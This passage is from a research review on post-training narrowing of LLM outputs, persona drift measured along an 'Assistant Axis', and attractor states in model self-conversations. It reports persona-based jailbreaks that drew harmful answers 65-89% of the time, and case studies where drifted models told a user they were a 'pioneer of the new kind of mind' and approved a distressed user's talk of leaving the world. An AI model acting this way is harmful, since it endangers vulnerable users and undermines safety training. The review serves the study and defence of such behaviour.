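Part of the loss of variety is also welcome, since a base model's answers differ partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the drop on one set of programming tasks to narrowing among correct answers, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

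Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had Qwen and Llama models of many sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time", then labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied stories, which is hard to explain if the narrowness was in the base model all along. In the team's own training runs, models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced the variety further. A larger model learns a narrow set of examples more closely, so its own stories become narrower too.

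*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studies why so many machine-written characters are called Elara or Elias. It cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### The case that the favourites were already there

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that pretraining creates the convergence and post-training reveals or magnifies it. They first repeated the Infinity-Chat measurement at each stage of training for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3:

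| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

They conclude that answers are already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. This seems right for OLMo 3. But the Tülu 3 figures of 0.71 and 0.73 are about what Schaeffer's team found for answers with different ideas, so most of the narrowing this measure can detect in Tülu 3 came with preference training. The experiment also has no figures for base models, because they don't reliably answer requests.

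The second experiment tests whether the favourites depend on the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, as they should if fine-tuning creates them. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the images the researchers expected to see or dealt with the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), so the metaphors taught the model the format but nothing about those topics.

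The fine-tuned model still most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, while its images for hope varied more. The most common image for each topic appeared in 39% of 100 samples, averaged over the five topics. Changing the temperature and top-p settings altered this share but almost never changed which image was most common. Reversing the format ("Like [image], [topic] is") produced similar images, but they were less concentrated.

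Next, the team added a single metaphor for each test topic to the training data. Adding the metaphor the model already used most often raised its share to between 48% and 92% of samples, depending on the topic. When the team instead added the sixth most common metaphor, it appeared in only 1% to 12% of samples.

Some of the added metaphors were deliberately odd, comparing time to a sandwich, language to a potluck and nostalgia to a cupcake. The model did not reproduce any of them, even after 14 training passes over each example, and still wrote that time is a river in 48% of samples. It reproduced the sandwich metaphor only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

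The team concludes that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong, since five to seven copies did introduce it. They reply that even one copy is more than the post-training data contains for many of the answers models converge on. That is a fair point about rivers, but less so about Elias and his lighthouse, which appear in 3,053 stories.

One result also suggests that training data can make a model's favourite output less common. In a repeat of the experiment that trained all the model's weights, adding the cupcake cut photographs of nostalgia by 47 percentage points, to 32%, even though no sample mentioned a cupcake.

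The last experiment used no training. The team gave three base models the start of a sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and did the same for the other topics. The completions varied a good deal, and images for time included a rubber band and a worm. Then the team put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, as a chatbot might. The table shows the most common image for each topic with this opening added.

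| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Four cheerful words in the style of a chatbot made a base model about as predictable as a chat model. This is the best evidence that post-training uncovers the narrow range of outputs rather than creating it, because base models have had no post-training.

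The evidence from base models isn't entirely free of post-training's influence, though, because all three models are recent enough to have been trained on a lot of chatbot output from the web. Fortier's team suspects that Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge, had more of this text in its pretraining data. If so, some of the narrowness may come from the post-training of earlier models. Giving the same prompts to a base model from before chatbots were common would help settle this.

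### Sharpening and selecting

Many of the base model's favourites change after post-training, though they should stay the same if post-training just uncovered them. In Llama 3.1, only the river and the shadow were favourites both in the base model with the chatbot opening and in the version that had learned the format. A photograph replaced the time machine, a map replaced the bridge and a compass replaced the light. In OLMo 3 7B, the base model's favourite for time was a thief, but all the published sample answers from post-trained OLMo 3 models compare time to a river.

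The formula for preference training can't produce such a switch between equally good answers, because raising probabilities to a power keeps them in order. But a change in the prompt can. A base model is trained on many kinds of text, and a bare prompt doesn't settle which kind it is continuing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it continues as if on a page of well-known sayings, where "river" has a 90% probability, and a 90% chance that it continues in some looser style, where "river" has a 5% probability. The overall probability of "river" is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%. If a chatbot opening makes the page of sayings almost certain, the overall probability rises to about 90%, even though the probabilities within each kind of text haven't changed.

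The opening has selected one of the many kinds of text that the model can write. Another cue might select another kind, with a different favourite. This fits what Fortier and colleagues found when they put three example metaphors before the sentence instead. Llama's base model compared time to a river in 82% of samples when the examples were common, but in only 27% when they were less common, and no other image became dominant. Examples about nature led to images of mist, seeds and fog for the other topics. Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models hold several competing associations and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

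"Latent" is therefore ambiguous. In a weak sense, everything that some prompt can bring out of a network is latent in it, including the rubber band and the worm. In a stronger sense, a latent favourite would be one that the base model had all along, at a definite but hidden strength. The experiments support only the weak sense. A river appears in 27% of samples after one set of examples and 82% after another, so the base model's preference for it has no single strength to uncover. The base model has tendencies that depend on context, and post-training makes one of those contexts permanent.

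This is close to the many-characters view, although a writing style is less than a full character. Pretraining supplies most of the candidate answers and ranks them within each kind of text. Post-training selects the kind of text, may strengthen the preference for the top-ranked answers, and can add new favourites if its data repeat them often enough.

I'm less persuaded by the suggestion from Fortier's team that changes after pretraining may not be enough to fix the problem. The varied data in OLMo 3's Instruct line already count against it. So does *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), which found that models can also be too diverse.

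They start from the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the three coffee jokes, this is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises it to 0.64. They then divide the model's figure by the figure for the people it should resemble. The ratio is above 1 if the model is too uniform and below 1 if it is too varied. In the coffee example, with the base model as the standard, it is 1.7. For answers that rarely match exactly, such as computer programs, they use average similarity instead.

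Skobelev and colleagues tested four small chat models from Google and Alibaba. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were more uniform than people's. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied than the human ones. Fine-tuning on human answers moved both the high and the low ratios towards 1. The researchers also prove that the model's chance of a coincidence can't differ from the human one by more than the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. A model that learns the human distribution well enough must therefore produce answers about as varied as people's.

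Springer's team, by contrast, found that more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied. The two results are consistent if a model takes on the variety of the data it learns from, because survey answers from thousands of people are more varied than the usual instruction data.

### Is a favourite metaphor a disposition?

A chat model that answers "river" four times in five when someone asks for a metaphor for time is disposed to make that comparison, if being disposed to do something means doing it in a large enough share of cases. This disposition shows up in ordinary use, unlike the effects of endless repetition.

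But the stable tendency may be to converge on whichever option is most likely, rather than on rivers in particular. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and tried several ways to get rid of the usual names. When they banned the common ones, the models converged on other names, many of which no real person has. Having the model write the story with blanks and then propose several sets of names with probabilities worked much better. With an added penalty for names it had already used, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%.

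We can infer very little about whether a model is honest or safe from its preference for rivers or the name Elara. A narrow range of answers isn't a defect in itself. When a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, its answers are narrow in the way its developers want.

Narrowness matters more on questions where reasonable people disagree. Some of the Think line's largest losses in OLMo 3, of 78% and 79%, came on a set of contested topics and a test of common misconceptions. Even these losses need careful interpretation, because in a separate test for contradictions, the model's answers to the contested questions still often contradicted each other.

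Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish between two possible problems, a model giving one perspective by default and a model becoming unable to give another when asked. They fine-tuned three models on everyday decisions in which two cultural values conflict, such as individual choice and the wishes of a group, and always rewarded the same side. Very early in training, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to take the other side.

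Dierking and colleagues found that models that had stopped following the instruction usually also couldn't tell which of two answers expressed the opposing value, so they mostly weren't refusing. Training them only to recognise such answers restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly in place.

For metaphors, the ability seems only partly reduced. When Schaeffer's team asked models to be startling or to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

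## Do long conversations bring out another character?

A chat model's preference for rivers shows up in its first reply, but some changes in its behavior appear only as a conversation goes on. For example, a model may start out polite and cautious, and later tell the user that the two of them have discovered a new kind of mind. This gradual move away from the Assistant persona is called persona drift.

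### Instructions that wear off

Early studies measured how well models kept following their system prompts, rather than changes in the Assistant itself. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with a different system prompt, such as one to reply in French and one to be very happy. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the message it had just received with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that detects French. Averaged across 200 conversations, the copies followed their own instructions less and less over eight rounds, and they also began to follow each other's.

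The team suspected that the model follows the system prompt less closely over a conversation because its attention to the prompt declines. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. This shows only that attention and adherence to the prompt decline together. But artificially boosting attention to the system prompt helped the model keep to its instructions, which gives the explanation some support.

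Post-training builds the Assistant persona into the model's weights, so the persona doesn't depend on a system prompt. To find out whether it fades during long conversations, researchers needed a way to measure it.

### A map of characters

Lu and colleagues built one from the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which makes 1,200 replies. The questions were meant to distinguish the characters, for example by asking about people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each reply was fully in character, partly in character or not in character.

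For each role, the team averaged the activations from the middle of the network over all the tokens of the replies that passed. The result is a role vector, a list of numbers that represents the model playing that role. They then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors to find the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction with the next most variation, and so on.

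The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. When the team added the models' ordinary replies to the map, the replies fell 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the other main directions, they were much nearer the middle.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

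Assistant Axis = (average activation in default replies) − (average of the role vectors)

The second average uses only replies that were fully in character. A reply's position on the axis is its projection, or how far its activation extends in that direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the default was (4, 1) and the average role was (1, 1). The axis would be (3, 0), so only the first number would count. Replies at (2, 5) and (2, −5) would have the same position on the axis, even though they could come from completely different characters. The axis therefore measures how far a model is from the Assistant but shows little about which character it has become instead.

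The subtraction would put the default at one end whatever roles the team had chosen. More interestingly, this axis lines up well with the leading direction of the map, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model, though that result depends on the list of roles. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used a different set of social roles with smaller Qwen and Llama models. Its leading direction ran from small-scale to large-scale roles, and the default assistant was at the third or fourth of five levels. So being like the Assistant isn't always the main way characters differ inside a network. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction to anyone repeating the work, because the leading direction might be something else in another model.

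### Pushing a model along the axis

A direction in the activations may accompany a behaviour without affecting it. To check, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the axis to the activations as the models wrote, a technique called steering. They chose 50 roles that the models normally play while still identifying themselves as AIs, such as a lawyer or a debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?"

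Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen tended to say it was human. When asked to be an economist, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to claim nonhuman identities, and Llama claimed human and nonhuman ones equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose.

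Steering towards the Assistant also substantially reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell a model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions on their own. With steering, the models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested a boycott, where it had suggested sabotage without steering.

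*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated this kind of test with Qwen 3 32B in nine languages and a different jailbreak. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the share of replies that gave clear help with a harmful request from 51% to 23%, while steering away raised it to 58%. The paper's English axis, built from only 30 roles and 50 questions, was almost identical to the published one. The basic measurement therefore seems reliable, at least in this model.

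The axis appears to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from chat models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models wrote more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer who had a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. This suggests that post-training built the Assistant from helpful human characters that the base model could already write, and added facts such as that it is an AI.

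### Which conversations cause drift

Next, Lu and colleagues measured positions on the axis during whole conversations. Three stronger models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, took turns playing the user. For each of four subjects, the team wrote five kinds of user with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models had no system prompt.

In conversations about coding and writing, all three models stayed close to the Assistant. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness, even though nobody was trying to break them. This happened whichever model played the user.

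The team also looked at which user messages came just before replies far from the Assistant. Some pressed the model to reflect on itself or describe its experiences, as in "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out". Others shared painful feelings or asked for writing in a particular voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits came before replies close to the Assistant.

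Coding conversations may be less stable than this suggests. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations, including frontier models, on a real programming session of 1,242 turns. They copied the model's context at 12 points in the session and asked each copy an unrelated question, which left the session undisturbed. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A model might say in a new chat that it has no favourite programming language, but say after the session that it loves Python.

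On a four-point scale (0 to 3) of how Assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the session than after the filler. The gap was often present at the first measurement and didn't steadily grow. A short reminder with an example of the expected style restored the usual manner in nearly all the models the team tried it on, but control reminders suggested that almost any such interruption might work.

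This test is broader than that of Lu and colleagues, whose models were all open, were well short of the frontier, and either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. It also measures milder behaviour, since admitting to a favourite programming language is much less serious than encouraging a delusion. The session came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so models from other companies were continuing a conversation in which another model had written the assistant's lines. Some of the change could be imitation of that model's style.

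### Is length to blame?

Averaged over many conversations, the models' positions on the axis fell turn by turn in therapy and philosophy. Length alone may not explain this, because the conversations also changed as they went on. Lu and colleagues therefore used the wording of each user message to predict the position of the model's next reply and how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The wording accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in movement (R² of 0.10).

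The latest message predicted the model's overall position well but its most recent movement poorly. We would expect this if each message more or less sets the position afresh. If the effects of successive messages added up instead, the latest message would predict the most recent movement better than the overall position. If each message does set the position afresh, positions fell over 15 turns mainly because the users' messages became more emotional or more probing.

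These figures are not conclusive, however. The analysis combined all four subjects, so part of the high R² may only reflect the difference between messages about code and messages about grief. The users were also responding to the model, so a slightly strange answer can lead a user to write a stranger message, which then moves the model further.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) found that, in simulated conversations, a single message written to bring out a trait was enough to shift the model's score for that trait in the intended direction, even though the messages around it were aimed at other traits.

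The cleanest way to isolate the effect of length is to ask the same question after conversations of different lengths. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, did this with seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They assigned each model a fictional character, such as the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000, and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. They then cut each conversation off at ten different points and asked the same test questions after each cutoff.

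As the conversations grew longer, the models' answers to personality questions became less like the assigned character's and more like those of the same model with no character assigned. The models also refused harmful requests more often. They lost their characters faster in conversations about everyday tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon, than in interviews about the character's life. None of the conversations came close to filling the context window, so the character descriptions were still in it.

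Here, longer conversations moved the models towards the Assistant. This is consistent with what Li and colleagues found, if a system prompt gradually loses influence to the recent conversation. In that case, two copies with different instructions pick up each other's habits when they talk to each other. A model that has played a vampire for 80 rounds but keeps getting requests for recipes goes back to being an assistant, because post-training taught it to answer such requests that way.

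Lu and colleagues saw the same return to the Assistant in a conversation that began with a jailbreak. Qwen agreed to play a broker of inside information and moved far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background kept it there, but a series of ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, brought it back. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half the attempts, although it had answered the earlier harmful questions every time.

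Some evidence also suggests that drift levels off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far smaller models' token probabilities were from GPT-4.1's as a conversation went on. The gap settled around a fairly constant level for each model, and reminding the model of its goal usually lowered it. They estimated this level by fitting a straight line, ΔD = a + bD, where D is the current gap and ΔD is the change in it. If b is negative, large gaps tend to shrink, and the change is zero at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

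These conversations lasted only about ten turns, and a short, noisy series tends to give a negative b even when nothing is pulling the gap back. The study is also about keeping to a task rather than keeping a character. It is still a useful counterexample to the assumption that errors must pile up in longer conversations.

### From drift to harm

A model that has left the Assistant persona isn't necessarily dangerous. Lu and colleagues had a model answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, recorded its position on the axis, and then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model answered the second question harmfully. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Position therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers (the square of the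 correlation).

When a model is far from the Assistant, whether it gives harmful answers depends largely on the role it is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Replies close to the Assistant very rarely led to harm, so closeness to the Assistant predicts safety better than distance predicts harm.

The roles in this test came from a prompt. The evidence that drift during a conversation can cause harm is a handful of case studies with simulated users, which show that the problem can occur but not how often. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen hedged at first, then moved away from the Assistant character and told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In others, Qwen promised to be a lonely user's companion forever, and Llama approved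 when a distressed user talked of leaving the world behind.

Studies of chatbots suggest that something similar happens outside the laboratory. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested models on 677 conversation histories taken from the transcripts of 18 people who said they had experienced delusional spirals while using chatbots. Current models still behaved in ways associated with such spirals, and newer models, bigger models and models that reason before answering weren't consistently better. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), comments on long conversations describe GPT-4o claiming to be conscious, while GPT-5 more often kept to its position as a machine, though it sometimes still encouraged the user's ideas. Neither study looked inside the models, so persona drift is only one possible explanation. A model that remains the Assistant but agrees too readily could produce many of the same replies.

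### Holding a model near the Assistant

If drift causes some of these replies, preventing the movement should prevent the replies. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes the network's activations only when they are too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 12, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 7, the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 10. The parts of the activation that lie in other directions don't change.

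The name is confusing because the formula sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the method to stop models from gaming their tasks, calls this version a "floor" and uses "cap" only for a maximum.

Lu and colleagues set τ at roughly the Assistant's typical position and applied the formula in several neighbouring layers at once, eight of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. This capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence didn't fall, and a few rose slightly. When the team replayed the case studies with the same user messages, the capped models hedged about consciousness and gently encouraged isolated users to talk to other people.

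The reduction is large, but these jailbreaks originally worked at least 65% of the time, so roughly a quarter or more of attempts would still succeed. The team also picked the best of many settings using the same kinds of test, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

The method needs more work before anyone uses it outside English. Yoo and colleagues extracted the axis separately in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili, whereas two separate English extractions scored 0.97. Random variation explains only a little of this, because two Swahili extractions agreed at 0.89. With the English threshold, Qwen's average default position was high enough in English and too low in all 30 other languages. A cap set in English would therefore keep altering perfectly ordinary replies in Swahili. (GPT-5.6 Sol translated all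 the prompts and no human checked them, which could account for some of the difference.)

### Which character appears?

Long conversations support the many-characters view better than repetition or high temperature did. After the model drifts, its replies are fluent and respond closely to the user. The direction in which it drifts also exists in base models, where it separates consultants from mystics. Marks and colleagues count this as direct evidence for their version of the view.

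The success of capping is weak evidence for this view, because holding a model near the Assistant should reduce bad replies whether the model was taking on another character, malfunctioning or revealing a hidden self. The variation in the replies is more informative. If drift uncovered one hidden self, it should look much the same with every user. Instead, Qwen became a fellow discoverer for the user with a theory of machine consciousness, a devoted companion for the lonely user and a criminal for the user who asked for one.

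The mystical voice that both Llama and Gemma adopted under strong steering may reflect the choice of roles, so it is not clear evidence for the uncovering view. Steering away from the Assistant means steering towards the average of the other roles, and the list of those roles included ghosts, bards, oracles and prophets. A list of ordinary jobs, such as plumber and accountant, might well have produced a different voice.

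Anthropic describes drift as a move "toward another character", but a position on the axis can't confirm that there is another character, let alone identify it. Persona vectors could help. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced them as directions for single traits, such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding such a vector to a model's activations produces the trait, and both prompts and training data can strengthen or weaken it. Measuring sycophancy and the Assistant Axis in the same conversation would show whether a model that encourages a delusion has moved away from the Assistant or has become a more flattering version of it.

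There may be no sharp line between the Assistant and the roles it plays. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features of a small Gemma model when it replied as itself, when it played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and when it wrote stories. Many of the features associated with the Assistant were also present in the roles, but they were mostly absent from characters in the stories. On this evidence, a model is still partly the Assistant when it plays a janitor, but not when it writes a story about one.

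They also found features that separate detached replies from immersed ones, in which the model speaks as the character instead of describing how it would play it. One of these features was active in 4% of ordinary Assistant replies, but in up to 23% when the user expressed stress. Some of the replies became theatrical, with stage directions. Suppressing the features restored the model's usual manner. In longer conversations, Gemma switched to the immersed style at once, while a small Llama model shifted gradually over several turns.

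All four roles shared features with the Assistant, including one that makes the model validate the user's emotions. That feature was active in at least 99.5% of each role's replies. If larger models work the same way, the Assistant's own habit of comforting people may be a major reason the companion promises to stay with a lonely user forever.

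## What models drift towards when they talk to each other

Lu and colleagues found that the wording of the user's latest message predicted much of a model's distance from the Assistant persona. In self-conversation, two copies of a model answer each other after an opening line, without a user. Any steady drift in one direction must therefore come from the opening line, the set-up or the model.

An attractor state is a style or subject that a model's open-ended conversations regularly end up in. The term comes from the mathematics of changing systems, where the usual example is a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever you drop it.

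### Spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4

The best-known attractor appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them an opening prompt such as "You have complete freedom", and let them talk for 30 turns. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their language became spiritual or poetic. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

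The 90% to 100% figure refers only to talk of consciousness. For the spiritual endings, the system card gives only the word "most", though people often apply the figure to them too, as the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* does.

A word count of 200 conversations shows how uniform they were. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. The spiral emoji, which became a sort of emblem of these conversations, appeared in only 16.5% of them, and a single conversation contained 2,725 spirals, about nine tenths of the total.

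Claude also reached this state when it had a task. In automated alignment tests, some of which assigned it a harmful role, it did so within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. In one test, an auditor program tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude began by planning a secret network with darknet nodes and dead drops, then wrote about the "profound beauty" of understanding the system, and ended with lines about a gateless gate. These tests are better evidence of a general tendency than the open-ended conversations, because nobody had invited Claude to talk about whatever it liked. But a human auditor would probably have changed the subject long before turn 50.

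When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually said goodbye before the conversation turned spiritual.

*Claude Finds God* (2025), an *Asterisk* magazine interview with Bowman and Fish, describes what they saw while running these experiments at Anthropic. Sam Bowman had tried to reproduce a darker kind of conversation that circulates online, full of prophecy and computer-terminal imagery. Prompts that pushed towards it produced almost none of it, and the bliss kept appearing. A prompt can steer the copies elsewhere, he says, but if they are simply told to discuss some topic, they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then move into the bliss.

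### Later Claude models

The bliss pattern faded in later Claude models. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of each of several models, with openings that told the copies they could act freely. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, whose conversations also ended differently.

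| Model | Typical or notable ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

From the 4.5 generation onwards, none of the conversations ended in bliss. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2.

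The attractor can vanish between one version and the next, so it is hard to treat as a basic property of all language models, or even of all Claude models. The system card doesn't say what Anthropic changed. It describes the differences between models as distinct "personalities" but leaves open whether they are anything more than trained habits of style. The models did share a lack of direction. Some pairs invented a small project, such as writing a sonnet together, but drifted away from it within a few turns.

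### Other developers' models

A survey of other models in early 2026 used much the same design. Two copies of a model talked for 30 turns, starting from one of five vague openings, with a system prompt that called the model a helpful assistant. For most of the leading models, the conversations ended in a way particular to that model, and this stayed roughly the same across the five openings.

Copies of GPT-5.2 drafted protocols and then issued improved versions of them. When told at the start to talk about climbing, they began with ordinary advice, then discussed why gyms grade their routes differently, and then tried to optimise a sentence for explaining this to strangers. They ended by repeating the same two slogans about local grades to each other. A system prompt that banned frameworks, versions and decision trees delayed the habit of writing protocols, but the copies had produced a branching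 decision procedure by turn 22.

Grok 4.1 Fast's conversations ended in capital letters and made-up physics. The open OLMo models' conversations had no single end point, though some got stuck in endless goodbyes.

One reader noticed that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in the survey's transcripts seemed to know from the start that they were two AIs, which a prompt about being a helpful assistant wouldn't have told them. The reader suspected that the experiment had used a different system prompt, which was still in the code but supposedly switched off. If so, some of the conversation about AI minds may have come from that prompt.

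The other problem concerned a strange ending in which one copy claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. That message began with a label that Claude's chat format appears to use for a human's turn, and the message before it was just the word "complete". The reader suggested that the model had lost track of whose turn it was and started continuing a document. The other copy replied with a question, so the conversation would have continued without the 30-turn limit. The survey's lead author had seen this ending only once and agreed that the reader's explanation was plausible.

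A stray label can therefore seem to reveal what a model secretly believes, and the same transcript would have been very striking as a screenshot. But neither problem affects the GPT-5.2 conversation about climbing or would explain why Anthropic's tests of successive models, which used similar openings, had such different results.

Another reader objected that openings about freedom and exploration already sound a bit like the language of a retreat. The climbing example is a partial answer for GPT-5.2, and the 13% figure from alignment tests is a better one for Claude Opus 4.

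### Debates with measurable end points

It is easy to read too much into transcripts like these, so measurements help. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 subjects, from zoos to the death penalty. They gave one side reasons to support a proposal and the other reasons to oppose it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. Most of the models were small or a generation old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself for only ten turns because of the cost.

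A separate program turned each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar content near each other. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding for its subject from each one, so that messages about zoos and taxes wouldn't be far apart just because their subjects differed. They then compared where each model's debates with itself ended.

Their basin separation score asks whether a model's end points are closer to each other than to those of its nearest rival:

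S(A) = (average squared distance from A's end points to the nearest rival's) / (average squared distance from A's end points to their own centre)

The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above one to mean that a model has a region of its own. But a score above one is guaranteed. The average squared distance between two groups of points always equals the spread of one group, plus the spread of the other, plus the squared distance between their centres. If W is a group's spread, B is the rival and d is the distance between centres, the score is

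S(A) = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + d²/W(A)

Two models with identical sets of end points would score 2. Only the last term shows that the centres are apart, and the published figures are detailed enough to work it out:

| Model | Score | Part due to the rival's spread | Part due to distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 0.24 | 1.07 |
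| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Gemini scores far higher than Haiku, mainly because the end points of the model it is compared with are more scattered than its own. The centres are about equally far apart relative to each model's own spread.

The silhouette score, a different statistic in the same work, is more informative. It is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping end points by model gave a very low score of 0.066, although shuffling the labels showed that this was unlikely to be chance. So the way a debate ends carries some information about which model was debating, but the models' end points overlap heavily.

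Debates on different subjects also did not generally become more alike, as they would if each model drifted towards the same end point whatever the subject. They did for three of the eight models, but for the other five, the end points were more spread out across subjects than the first turns had been.

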